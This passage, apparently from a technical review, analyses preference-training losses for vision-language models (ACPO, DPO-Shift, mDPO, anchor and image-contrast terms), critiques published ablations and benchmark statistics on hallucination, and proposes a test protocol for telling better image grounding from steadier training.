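In the worked example, the coefficient of 0.5 halves a push that is already a few billionths. If the rejected reward is negative and the pair has not reached its target, the coefficient is at its upper limit of 0.95, and the loss is identical to DPO-Shift with the same coefficient. Huang and colleagues used that coefficient for their DPO-Shift baseline. The two methods therefore have practically the same gradient throughout training for long answers whose rejected reward is below zero.

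There are two kinds of pair where they do differ. The table compares the push on the chosen and on the rejected answer.

| Pair | Target | ACPO's coefficient | ACPO: chosen, rejected | DPO-Shift at 0.95: chosen, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens each, rewards +1 and −4 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.008, 0.008 | 0.008, 0.008 |
| 100 tokens each, rewards +10 and −20 | 20 | 0.50 | about 0, about 0 | about 0, about 0 |
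| 1 token each, rewards +0.05 and −2 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.34, 0.10 | 0.12, 0.12 |
| 100 tokens each, rewards +1 and +0.5 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.30, 0.09 | 0.37, 0.35 |

With one-token answers, the target is so low that the pair soon reaches it, and the model keeps training on the chosen answer at about three times the strength of DPO-Shift. The reward anchor has a similar effect on "Yes" and "No".

The last row shows a side effect that occurs when the rejected answer has become more likely than under the reference model. In that case $r_l$ is positive, and a pair that is short of its target gets a negative $\alpha^*$. The limit raises it to 0.3, the weakest push available, although the model has not yet learned the preference. Huang and colleagues discuss the limits for negative rejected rewards, which they describe as the dominant case, but both rewards can rise early in training. Then the threshold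 at which the chosen answer loses likelihood is 3.3 times $|g_w|^2$, so ACPO protects that answer more strongly than the anchor does at the first step.

The coefficient at the first step is ambiguous. The rejected reward is zero, so the method avoids dividing by zero by replacing the denominator with a number of magnitude 0.00001. The coefficient is 0.3 if that number is positive and 0.95 if it is negative, so someone reimplementing ACPO has to choose the sign.

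The size of the difference also depends on whether the coefficient is computed per pair or per batch. Huang and colleagues define the target for a pair and use pair lengths in the final formula, but elsewhere they say they compute the coefficient per batch and write $\tau_{\text{batch}}$, which they never define. Suppose a batch has two pairs of 100-token answers, one with rewards of +18 and −36 and the other with +2 and −4. The average rewards are +10 and −20, so a shared coefficient would be 0.5. The lagging second pair would then receive a push of 0.018 on the chosen answer and 0.009 on the rejected one. If the second pair had its own coefficient, that coefficient would be at the upper limit, and the push would be about 0.003 on each answer. The shared coefficient gives the second pair a stronger push that favours the chosen answer because the first pair is far past its target. This could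 produce a real difference from DPO-Shift even for long answers.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), which cites ACPO, directly addresses the vanishing weight. It weakens the rejected answer's contribution and controls how quickly the loss flattens out, so that the chosen answer keeps receiving a learning signal.

### ACPO's reward curves and benchmark scores

Huang and colleagues trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3, starting from checkpoints that had received supervised training but no preference training. They used about 320,000 proprietary preference pairs of three kinds. For descriptions, GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and the model wrote the rejected ones, sometimes without the image. For multiple-choice questions and text recognition, they sampled at least 32 answers and sorted them by fixed rules. In the remaining pairs, one answer followed a formatting instruction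 and the other did not. They trained for one epoch with a batch size of 32, a beta of 0.1 and the vision encoder frozen.

Under DPO, the chosen reward rose briefly, then declined to about +2, while the rejected reward fell to about −25. Under ACPO, the chosen reward stayed near +10 and the rejected reward ended near −20. DPO's chosen reward still ended above its starting value of zero, so its decline was a fall from a peak and not likelihood displacement.

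Huang and colleagues compared ACPO with DPO-Shift and three other losses. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one that aims for a fixed margin. SimPO drops the reference model and divides the log-probability by the answer's length. $\beta$-DPO adjusts beta for each batch. The table shows the POPE scores and, where they plotted it, how the chosen reward changed.

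| Method | Chosen reward at the end | POPE, 14B | POPE, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 88.48 | 88.80 |
| DPO | About +2, after a higher peak | 86.89 | 86.85 |
| IPO | Almost unchanged | 88.71 | 85.57 |
| SimPO | Not comparable | 87.81 | 83.26 |
| $\beta$-DPO | Not plotted | 87.23 | 79.99 |
| DPO-Shift | About half of ACPO's gain | 89.00 | 86.87 |
| ACPO | About +8.5 to +10 | 89.22 | 89.32 |

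The results for the 14-billion-parameter model do not support a close link between the chosen reward and hallucination. DPO-Shift came within 0.22 points of ACPO with about half the gain in chosen reward, and IPO scored slightly above the untrained model although its rewards hardly changed. The better methods on this model all avoided DPO's 1.6-point drop.

The evidence for ACPO is much stronger on the 8-billion model. ACPO raised the POPE score by 0.5 points over the untrained model, while every other method lowered it and DPO-Shift did no better than DPO. Because ACPO and DPO-Shift have the same gradient on most long pairs, ACPO's advantage over DPO-Shift probably comes from the short answers, the early phase of training or the shared coefficient. POPE's answers are one word long, and ACPO's training on the chosen answer stays strong for answers that short. None of the published comparisons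 separates these explanations. Huang and colleagues show reward curves for only one model and don't give its size, so readers can't check whether the 8-billion model's rewards behaved differently.

The ACPO paper reports that ACPO's gains over DPO on the main hallucination benchmarks are statistically significant, based on repeatedly resampling the test results. This resampling accounts for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. The significance test also compared ACPO only with DPO, so it doesn't show whether the 0.22-point lead over DPO-Shift is significant.

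ACPO also did well outside POPE. With the 14-billion model, it scored 0.570 on MM-IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions, compared with 0.480 for the untrained model and 0.500 for DPO. The training data included pairs built for this skill, so the result shows that ACPO learned from them better than DPO did. On the English part of OCRBench v2, which tests reading text in images, ACPO scored 0.485, DPO 0.479 and the untrained model 0.456. DPO achieved most of the improvement there despite its fall from the peak.

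Two ablations on the 14-billion model test the parts of the method:

| Version | MMBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| Full ACPO | 0.830 | 89.22 |
| Coefficient fixed at 1 | 0.830 | 86.89 |
| Fixed target instead of one that grows with length | 0.808 | 88.51 |

With a coefficient of 1, the loss is DPO, so the middle row is the DPO baseline. Comparing against it shows that some weakening of the rejected term helps on POPE, but not that the weakening has to adapt. DPO-Shift, the natural control for that, reached 89.00 on this model.

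The last row is more informative. The paper's table describes the fixed target as beta, which would be 0.1. Pairs reach such a low target almost at once, so the coefficient would spend most of training at its lower limit of 0.3. This version kept most of the improvement on POPE but lost 2.2 percentage points on MMBench, which measures general ability. That fits the DPO-Shift results, where low coefficients also did the most harm. Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to weaker gradients on long reasoning answers. But under the formula, a lower target gives long pairs more weight, so it seems more likely that the push on the rejected answer was too weak to teach the preference.

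### The Gemini comparison and the attention maps

Huang and colleagues also used Gemini to compare ACPO's answers with those of each baseline on held-out questions. They hid which model wrote each answer and showed each pair in both orders, and the answers were similar in average length. Gemini preferred ACPO to every baseline, and to DPO in the large majority of cases.

These precautions rule out the usual biases of a model acting as judge, but the judging criteria favour ACPO. Gemini received the chosen answer as the gold standard and had to decide which response was closer to it, as well as which was better grounded and had fewer hallucinations. A model trained to keep the chosen answers more likely should write answers that resemble them more, including in style. The result therefore confirms that the higher chosen reward carries over to new questions. Judging hallucination separately,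 from the image and without the reference answer, would have tested grounding more directly.

The attention analysis has a narrower basis. Huang and colleagues summed each model's attention to the image while it generated an answer, and found that ACPO's total was 4.66 percent higher than DPO's on average and 13.9 percent higher at its peak. These totals, too, lack a comparison with the model before training. The heatmaps come from a single case, and Huang and colleagues describe DPO's loss of attention to the image as episodic, so it does not happen in every answer.

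More attention to the image also doesn't mean that the answer depends more on it. A model can attend to a region and still write what the preceding words suggest, and it can read the one relevant detail with little total attention. Changing the image and checking whether the answer changes with it would test this dependence. HallusionBench, one of the benchmarks in the ACPO experiments, partly does this by using some of its questions with both an original image and an edited version. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 70.0 on it after ACPO, the best of the methods compared, but a single overall score doesn't show how often the answer changed with the image.

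Huang and colleagues name their proprietary dataset as a limitation and suggest testing ACPO on public preference data, multi-turn conversations and online reinforcement learning. They also test DPO-Shift with only one coefficient and omit the remedies that act directly on the chosen answer, which are the reward anchor, DPO-Positive and the likelihood term. A developer who sees the chosen reward falling can try a fixed coefficient of 0.95 first, since it takes a one-line change and has no undefined cases. ACPO is worth the extra work mainly when the data contains many short answers, where its gradient differs most from that of the fixed coefficient.

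## Testing whether a remedy improves grounding or only steadies training

A remedy that keeps the chosen answer likely may make the model's answers depend more on the image, or it may only stop training from damaging the model. The chosen answer's reward cannot distinguish these two effects, because an answer can become more likely for reasons unrelated to the image.

### What the image adds to an answer's likelihood

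The log-probability of an answer splits into two parts:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid q) + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid q)}$$

An answer's log-probability given the image and question is the sum of a text part and an image part. The text part is the answer's log-probability given the question alone, which is where the language prior acts. The image part is the amount that seeing the image adds. The reference model's log-probability splits in the same way, so the chosen reward is beta times the sum of the two parts' changes from the reference model. The reward anchor depends only on this sum, so the model can lower the anchor loss by raising either part.

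Suppose the reference model gives a chosen caption a log-probability of −40 with the image and −60 without it, so the image part is 20. The table shows three possible results of training with a beta of 0.1.

| Trained model | With the image | Without the image | Change in text part | Change in image part | Chosen reward | Anchor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30 | −60 | 0 | +10 | +1 | 0.31 |
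| B | −30 | −45 | +15 | −5 | +1 | 0.31 |
| C | −50 | −80 | −20 | +10 | −1 | 1.31 |

Models A and B have the same anchor loss, but B's caption depends less on the picture than it did before training. Model C shows likelihood displacement, yet its caption depends on the picture as much as A's does.

The image-contrast term depends only on the image part, because the text part is identical on both sides and cancels. However, the model can lower this term by making the answer less likely with the degraded image, without making it more likely with the true one. A larger image part also shows only that the answer depends on the image. Grounding requires the answer to agree with the image too, so answers need a separate check for errors.

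*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind CW-DPO) bases its training method on a similar quantity, visual information dependency. This is the information that the image features carry about the answer beyond what the prompt gives, or the image part averaged over images and over the model's own answers. The method's calibration loss raises the difference between a good answer's log-probability with an enhanced image and with a degraded one. The enhanced input adds a close-up of the region the model attends to, and the degraded input has that region erased. Removing this loss on LLaVA-1.5-7B raised the share of AMBER descriptions that mention an object that isn't in the image from 29.3 to 33.1 percent, and lowered the POPE score from 87.4 to 86.2. The method has no reward anchor, so this result concerns the image part alone.

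Splitting the likelihood by type of word can also show where an increase comes from. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues had three trained models score the same correct chest X-ray reports and recorded which model gave the highest reward to the medical words. DPO came first on 14 percent of the reports, the medical method MMedPO on 27 percent and FIRE-MPO on 59 percent. On the non-medical words, DPO came first most often, on 36 percent. Three equal models would each come first on about a third of the reports. DPO's reward was therefore more concentrated in general phrasing than that of the other two, although this test doesn't show whether the gains on medical words came from the image.

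Measuring attention to the right region is a weak substitute for either split. Zhang and colleagues measured how much more LLaVA attended to the area containing the answer than to the rest of the picture, using questions about text in images. DPO raised this ratio from 14.7 to 15.6, but accuracy on the questions where attention was already well placed went from 66.3 to 65.7 percent.

### What the anchor adds in mDPO

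The most direct published evidence on images comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained Bunny with and without each of mDPO's two extra terms.

| Loss | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | CHAIR, answer level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 2.11 | 0.58 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 0.56 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 0.53 | 40.3 |
| DPO and image-contrast term | 2.50 | 0.48 | 34.3 |
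| All three (mDPO) | 2.96 | 0.42 | 27.0 |

The anchor raises the score by 0.08 when added to DPO alone and by 0.46 when the image-contrast term is also present. Wang and colleagues conclude that the image-contrast term is the key factor, and the small gain without it supports this. A term that responds only to the sum of the two parts does not specifically train the model to use the image.

The larger second figure needs another explanation. The image-contrast term itself may lower the chosen answer's likelihood, as described earlier, and the anchor may reverse the fall, though Wang and colleagues did not test this. Suppose the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability has length 3 with the true image and 4 with the degraded one, and the two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.9. In the units used earlier, the first step of the image-contrast term then changes the chosen answer's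 log-probability by $9 - 10.8 = -1.8$. The anchor adds 9, for a net rise of 7.2.

If this explanation is right, the chosen reward on held-out pairs should end lower with DPO and the image-contrast term than with DPO alone, and adding the anchor should raise it again. Logging the chosen reward in those three runs would test this.

The anchor's larger effect on CHAIR when the image-contrast term is present could also be due to chance. Answer-level CHAIR is computed from 300 answers. The anchor's effect is 12 answers without the image-contrast term, about one standard error, and 22 answers with it, about two standard errors. These effects differ by 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.5, so the CHAIR results are not good evidence that the two terms reinforce each other.

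That claim depends on the MMHal-Bench score, which comes from 96 questions. If the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of about two points, each of the four averages has a standard error of about 0.2. If the runs are also independent, the difference between 0.46 and 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.4, which is about as large as the difference.

By contrast, going from DPO to full mDPO lowers CHAIR by 17.3 points. That is more than four standard errors, too large a drop to be explained by which images the benchmark contains. These calculations account only for the choice of test questions. Wang and colleagues report a single figure for each setting and mention no repeated runs, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

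The choice of degraded image also affected the two benchmarks differently. All the runs below use the full mDPO loss.

| Degraded image | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | CHAIR, answer level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, 0–20% (default) | 2.96 | 0.42 | 27.0 |
| Crop, 20–50% | 2.92 | 0.42 | 33.7 |
| Mild alterations (MoCo v2) | 2.82 | 0.44 | 32.3 |
| A random other image | 2.81 | 0.46 | 40.7 |

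With a random image, CHAIR is 40.7, about the same as without the image-contrast term (40.3), but the MMHal-Bench score is 2.81, well above the 2.36 without the term. Contrasting the true image with an unrelated one therefore improved answers to questions but did not reduce invented objects in descriptions. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to random images being too easy to tell apart. Perhaps a model can learn from them to check whether the image fits the question without learning to name objects more accurately.

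### How mDPO compares with DPO on two models

Wang and colleagues also tested the untrained, DPO and mDPO versions of both Bunny and LLaVA-v1.5-7B on AMBER. The last column of the table is a rough estimate, from AMBER's coverage and CHAIR figures, of how many absent objects the model names for every 100 objects in the images.

| Model | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | CHAIR, answer level | AMBER coverage | Absent objects per 100 present |
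|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny | 2.11 | 0.58 | 43.0 | 75.6 | 8.2 |
| Bunny, DPO | 2.28 | 0.56 | 44.3 | 74.1 | 6.4 |
| Bunny, mDPO | 2.96 | 0.42 | 27.0 | 67.4 | 3.5 |
| LLaVA | 2.19 | 0.57 | 54.7 | 51.8 | 4.1 |
| LLaVA, DPO | 2.14 | 0.65 | 49.0 | 55.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA, mDPO | 2.39 | 0.54 | 35.7 | 52.4 | 2.4 |

mDPO beat DPO on every hallucination measure in the table for both models. DPO alone did little to improve Bunny, and it raised LLaVA's MMHal-Bench hallucination rate from 0.57 to 0.65.

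Domain experts also compared the two Bunny models' answers on MMHal-Bench. They judged mDPO's answer better or equally good on 89 percent of the questions and DPO's better on 11 percent. The first figure includes ties, so it doesn't show how often mDPO's answer was better. Wang and colleagues report that mDPO's scores rose with the amount of training data while DPO's did not.

Their argument that DPO neglects the image rests on another run, in which they removed every image from the preference data, trained Bunny with DPO on the questions and answers alone, and tested it with images as usual. It scored about the same on MMHal-Bench as the model trained with images, or slightly better. This suggests that DPO learned mainly from the text of the preferences. But DPO with images had gained only 0.17 points over the model before preference training, so the experiment compares two small gains that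 are hard to distinguish with a benchmark of 96 questions.

### Does the model make fewer errors by saying less?

Bunny's coverage on AMBER fell from 75.6 to 67.4 percent after mDPO. Wang and colleagues call the decrease minor given the improvement in quality and hallucination. By the estimate in the table, for every 100 objects in the images, the model named about 8 fewer objects that were present and about 5 fewer that were absent. Its descriptions became more accurate because mentions of absent objects fell by more than half, while mentions of present ones fell by only a ninth. Whether that is better for a user depends on how harmful it is to omit an object compared with inventing one.

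Stopping earlier could have produced this result without the model getting any better at reading the picture, if it names the obvious objects first and starts guessing towards the end. Leaving out objects at random would shorten the descriptions without changing the share of absent objects, so it would not explain the result. One way to test whether stopping earlier does is to cut the untrained model's descriptions until its coverage is also 67.4 percent and then compare the shares of absent objects.

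The evidence on LLaVA is stronger. After mDPO, the model's coverage was slightly higher than before training, and the estimated number of absent objects it mentioned fell by about 40 percent, so leaving out objects cannot explain the improvement over the untrained model. But its coverage was 2.7 points lower after mDPO than after DPO.

The AMBER measure most closely tied to the language prior is the rate at which a model mentions objects that the scene suggests but does not contain. For LLaVA, DPO lowered this rate from 4.1 to 2.3 percent, and mDPO lowered it to 2.4 percent. For Bunny, the rate fell from 6.0 percent to 4.8 percent with DPO and 2.4 percent with mDPO. The image-contrast term and the anchor in mDPO therefore reduced this type of error beyond what DPO achieved only for Bunny.

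The scores by question type show where Bunny's improvement on MMHal-Bench came from. Each type has 12 questions, and the maximum score is 6.

| Question type | Untrained | DPO | mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 3.92 | 3.25 | 3.08 |
| False premise (adversarial) | 0.83 | 1.50 | 4.17 |
| Comparison | 2.17 | 1.42 | 2.00 |
| Counting | 2.33 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Spatial relation | 2.67 | 2.67 | 3.25 |
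| Environment | 2.25 | 4.25 | 4.08 |
| Holistic description | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2.17 |
| Other | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.42 |

About half of mDPO's lead over DPO comes from the 12 questions with a false premise. A better score on these can mean that the model now checks the picture before accepting a premise, or that it has become more likely to reject any premise. The benchmark does not separate these explanations, because it doesn't include the same questions with pictures in which the premises are true.

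The attribute score fell from 3.92 to 3.25 under DPO and then to 3.08. The second drop amounts to two points in total across 12 answers, so it should not be attributed to the anchor or the image-contrast term. However, they did not reverse the first drop either.

### Anchor ablations in other papers

Cosgrove and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio to answer multiple-choice questions about recordings, using silence as the degraded input and removing each of the three terms in turn.

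| Loss | Accuracy on validation questions |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 56.0% |
| All three terms | 71.4% |
| Without DPO | 70.4% |
| Without the audio-contrast term | 68.9% |
| Without the anchor | 64.0% |

Removing the anchor lowered the score by 7.4 points, about three times as much as removing the audio-contrast term. In mDPO's own ablation, the order was reversed. The main reason is probably that the anchor acts as supervised training on single-letter answers. Training with only the anchor and the audio-contrast term, without comparing a right answer to a wrong one, scored within one point of the full loss.

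The result also fits the idea that a contrast term needs an anchor to repair the fall it causes in the chosen answer's likelihood, but does not confirm it. Confirming it would take a run with DPO alone, to see whether the contrast term helps or hurts without the anchor, and Cosgrove and colleagues report none. They also don't compare their method with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the correct letters, so a simpler loss may match the anchor's contribution.

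The size of the differences is uncertain for two reasons. Cosgrove and colleagues ran the ablation at a beta of 0.20, the value at which the full loss scored best on the same validation questions, which gives it an advantage over the reduced versions. With silence as the degraded input, the full loss also scored 66.7 percent on the test questions and 71.4 percent on the validation questions, and this 4.7-point gap is larger than the effect of removing DPO or the audio-contrast term.

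C3PO offers a second test of an anchor without an image-contrast term. Fang and colleagues removed the anchor for one of their five models, the reasoning model Orsta-R1.

| Version | CHAIR, answer level | CHAIR, object level | Sentences with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.7 | 8.5 | 30.6 |
| C3PO | 35.3 | 6.9 | 26.3 |
| C3PO without the anchor | 37.7 | 7.5 | 27.2 |

All three measures became slightly worse without the anchor. The first was measured on 300 images, so its 2.4-point change amounts to about seven captions, well under one standard error. As in mDPO, the anchor's effect without an image-contrast term is in the right direction but too small to distinguish from chance. Fang and colleagues generated the captions without random sampling, so the scores are reproducible for a given trained model, but this does not show how much they would change with a second training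 run.

The evidence that these remedies steady training is stronger than the evidence that they improve grounding. OPA-DPO's anchor and MPO's likelihood term both reduce repetitive or unreadable answers. This is useful, but it does not by itself mean that the model reads images more accurately.

### Independent reruns of mDPO

Wang and colleagues designed mDPO and ran the DPO baseline themselves. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues provide an independent comparison. They retrained both methods as baselines for FIRE-MPO on two models and three medical benchmarks, and had no obvious stake in which baseline did better.

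| Model | SLAKE | VQA-RAD | IU-Xray | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 55.3 | 56.8 | 71.6 | 61.21 |
| With DPO | 63.6 | 58.1 | 71.7 | 64.46 |
| With mDPO | 62.1 | 59.2 | 73.2 | 64.82 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63.2 | 54.3 | 72.2 | 63.24 |
| With DPO | 61.6 | 55.4 | 71.1 | 62.73 |
| With mDPO | 63.4 | 56.5 | 71.7 | 63.87 |

The paper reports results for open and closed questions separately on SLAKE and VQA-RAD. The combined figures here are calculated from those, using proportions of each question type inferred from the paper's other results.

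On average, mDPO leads DPO by 0.36 points on the first model and 1.14 on the second, far less than in the original experiments. On HuatuoGPT-Vision, which method leads depends on how the scores are averaged. The paper describes its average as covering all the reported metrics, but the numbers match an average over the three benchmarks. A plain average of the seven reported columns would put DPO ahead, 64.4 to 63.7, because mDPO's precision on chest X-ray reports was six points lower.

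On Qwen3-VL, mDPO seems to preserve accuracy more than improve it. On SLAKE's open questions, accuracy was 56.2 percent before training, 50.8 after DPO and 56.2 after mDPO. On VQA-RAD's open questions, it was 40.0 percent before training, 38.9 after DPO and 40.0 after mDPO. On closed questions, which offer fixed options, mDPO gained 0.6 points on SLAKE and 3.8 on VQA-RAD. These benchmarks measure medical accuracy rather than hallucination as such, so the rerun does not contradict mDPO's CHAIR results, but it does suggest that the benefit on newer models and other tasks is modest.

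Another experiment in the same paper casts doubt on the image-contrast term. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues started from FIRE-MPO without its own image term and added a comparison like mDPO's, which trains the model to prefer the correct phrases with the clean image over the same phrases with the relevant region covered in noise. Scores fell on all three benchmarks, and the average fell from 69.34 to 66.29. The training loss had a KL penalty but no reward anchor, so the fall in likelihood described above could explain the result, although the penalty should have limited it. They did not report the chosen answer's likelihood.

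Cropping was one of the worst ways to degrade the image for FIRE-MPO, with an average of 61.7 compared with 69.7 for noise on the relevant region, but it was the best choice in mDPO. A developer who moves the image-contrast term to a new domain will probably need to choose the degradation again.

C3PO includes a rerun of OPA-DPO, whose loss builds on all three of mDPO's terms, on five reasoning models. Compared with the untrained model, the change in answer-level CHAIR rate ranged from a 2.7-point fall to a 1.0-point rise, an average improvement of 0.8 points. Fang and colleagues adapted OPA-DPO from models that don't write a reasoning trace and tested it as a competitor to their own method. Even so, gains this small on 300 images do not establish that OPA-DPO reduces hallucination in reasoning models.

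Some papers report large gains from adding an image comparison but change other things at the same time. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) combines a preference between images with finer comparisons of text segments and single tokens. On Object HalBench, this method lowered LLaVA-1.6's hallucination rate to 4.9 percent, compared with 11.0 for DPO and 14.1 before training. On MMHal-Bench, the rate was 39.6 percent with CHiP, 43.8 with DPO and 42.7 before training. These results show that the combination beats DPO, but not how much of the lead comes from the image comparison.

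### A test protocol

Distinguishing better grounding from steadier training requires training with each loss term alone and with the terms together on the same data, measuring the image part directly, and repeating the runs. The published experiments don't combine all three. The first step is to train the following versions from the same starting model.

| Run | Purpose |
|---|---|
| DPO | Baseline |
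| DPO on the same pairs with the images removed | Shows how much of DPO's effect comes from the text |
| DPO and anchor | Effect of the anchor by itself |
| DPO and image-contrast term | Effect of the image comparison, including any fall in likelihood that it causes |
| All three terms | Shows whether the two additions reinforce each other |
| DPO and likelihood term | Shows whether the anchor does more than extra supervised training |

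Each run should get the same amount of tuning. A learning rate or beta that suits the full loss may not suit DPO, and tuning only the full loss would make the added terms look better than they are.

**Measuring the image part.** Before and after training, the model scores the chosen answers from a few hundred held-out pairs. It scores each answer with its true image, with a blank image and with images from other pairs. The difference between the true-image score and the others estimates the image part. The measurement takes only forward passes, because the model doesn't generate anything.

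A blank image is unlike anything in normal use, so the model may respond to it unpredictably. A swapped image is normal but may happen to fit the answer, especially if the answer is short. Using several swapped images per answer helps, and some of them should show similar scenes. The developer also has to choose how to combine the answer's log-probabilities across these images. If they are −50, −60 and −70, their average is −60, but the logarithm of the average probability is about −51 because the best-fitting image dominates it. The logarithm of the average probability is closer to the definition of the text part, while the average log-probability is less sensitive to a single lucky match. Either works if all runs use the same one.

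A control with swapped images is essential because the image-contrast term trains the model on degraded copies. The model may learn to recognize the degradation and lower the answer's likelihood whenever it sees a tiny crop. The image part measured with crops would then rise even if nothing else had changed. A rise that also appears with swapped images, which training never used for contrast, is much better evidence of improved grounding.

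**Crossing images and answers.** A stricter version uses two images, $m_1$ and $m_2$, with the same question and a correct answer for each:

$$S = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid m_1,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid m_2,q)} + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid m_2,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid m_1,q)}$$

Any preference for one answer over the other that comes from the text alone cancels, and so does any tendency to be more confident about one of the pictures. Take a photograph of a dog on a sofa and one of a cat on a sofa, each with its own caption:

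| | Dog caption, dog photo | Dog caption, cat photo | Cat caption, cat photo | Cat caption, dog photo | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −12 | −18 | −13 | −17 | 10 |
| After training | −8 | −13 | −9 | −12 | 8 |

Both correct captions have become about 55 times likelier, so the logged chosen reward would look excellent. But $S$ has fallen from 10 to 8, because the likelihood of the wrong captions rose by an even larger factor. The model has learned to write captions of this kind, but the picture now has less influence on which one it writes.

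HallusionBench offers a similar check on generated answers. One of its scores counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the image. Zhang and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B, before preference training, answered 48.2 percent of all questions correctly but scored only 13.9 percent on this stricter measure. After DPO the figures were 51.3 and 16.7 percent, and after their own method 55.6 and 26.4 percent. Their method therefore raised the stricter score by 12.5 points and the ordinary one by 7.4, as we would expect if the model were using the image better.

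Benchmark results should include hallucination rates together with coverage, answer length and, for yes/no questions, the share of "yes" answers. If two models differ in coverage, the developer can cut the longer descriptions to the length of the shorter ones and compare the error rates again. The developer should also pair each false-premise question with a second image in which the premise is true, so that a model cannot improve its score by contradicting every premise.

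The test also needs enough images to detect the anchor's effect. In mDPO's ablation, adding the anchor without the image-contrast term changed CHAIR by 4 points. For a difference of that size to equal two standard errors, each model would have to describe about 1,200 images, four times as many as Object HalBench contains. AMBER comes close, with 1,004.

Each version of the loss needs at least three training runs, and preferably five, with different random seeds. The seed determines the order of the pairs and the crops for the image-contrast term. A difference between two losses counts only if it is clearly larger than the spread between runs of the same loss. That spread can be considerable. For example, Zhang and colleagues' paper reports both 26.7 and 29.3 percent for their full method's hallucination rate on AMBER, without explaining the difference. The spread is also a result, because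 a remedy that steadies training should reduce it.

The next table gives the reading for a remedy compared with DPO alone, averaged over the repeated runs.

| Chosen reward | Image part with swapped images | Generated answers | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Fewer hallucinations at equal coverage | Better grounding |
| No higher | Higher | Fewer hallucinations at equal coverage | Better grounding, which did not come from the chosen answer's likelihood |
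| Higher | Unchanged | Fewer repetitive or broken answers, smaller spread between runs | Stability only |
| Higher | Lower | Closer to the chosen answers in style, no fewer hallucinations | The text part has grown, and the language prior with it |
| Either | Unchanged | Fewer hallucinations, but not at equal coverage | The model says less |
| Either | Higher with crops only | No fewer hallucinations | The model has learned to recognize the degraded images |

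The most important test of the anchor compares DPO plus the image-contrast term with all three terms together. If adding the anchor raises the chosen reward but leaves the image part unchanged, the anchor keeps the chosen answers likely and the image-contrast term improves grounding. If the image part also rises, the anchor contributes to grounding, at least when combined with the image-contrast term. If the run with a likelihood term does equally well on all these measures, the developer can choose between the anchor and the likelihood term on convenience.
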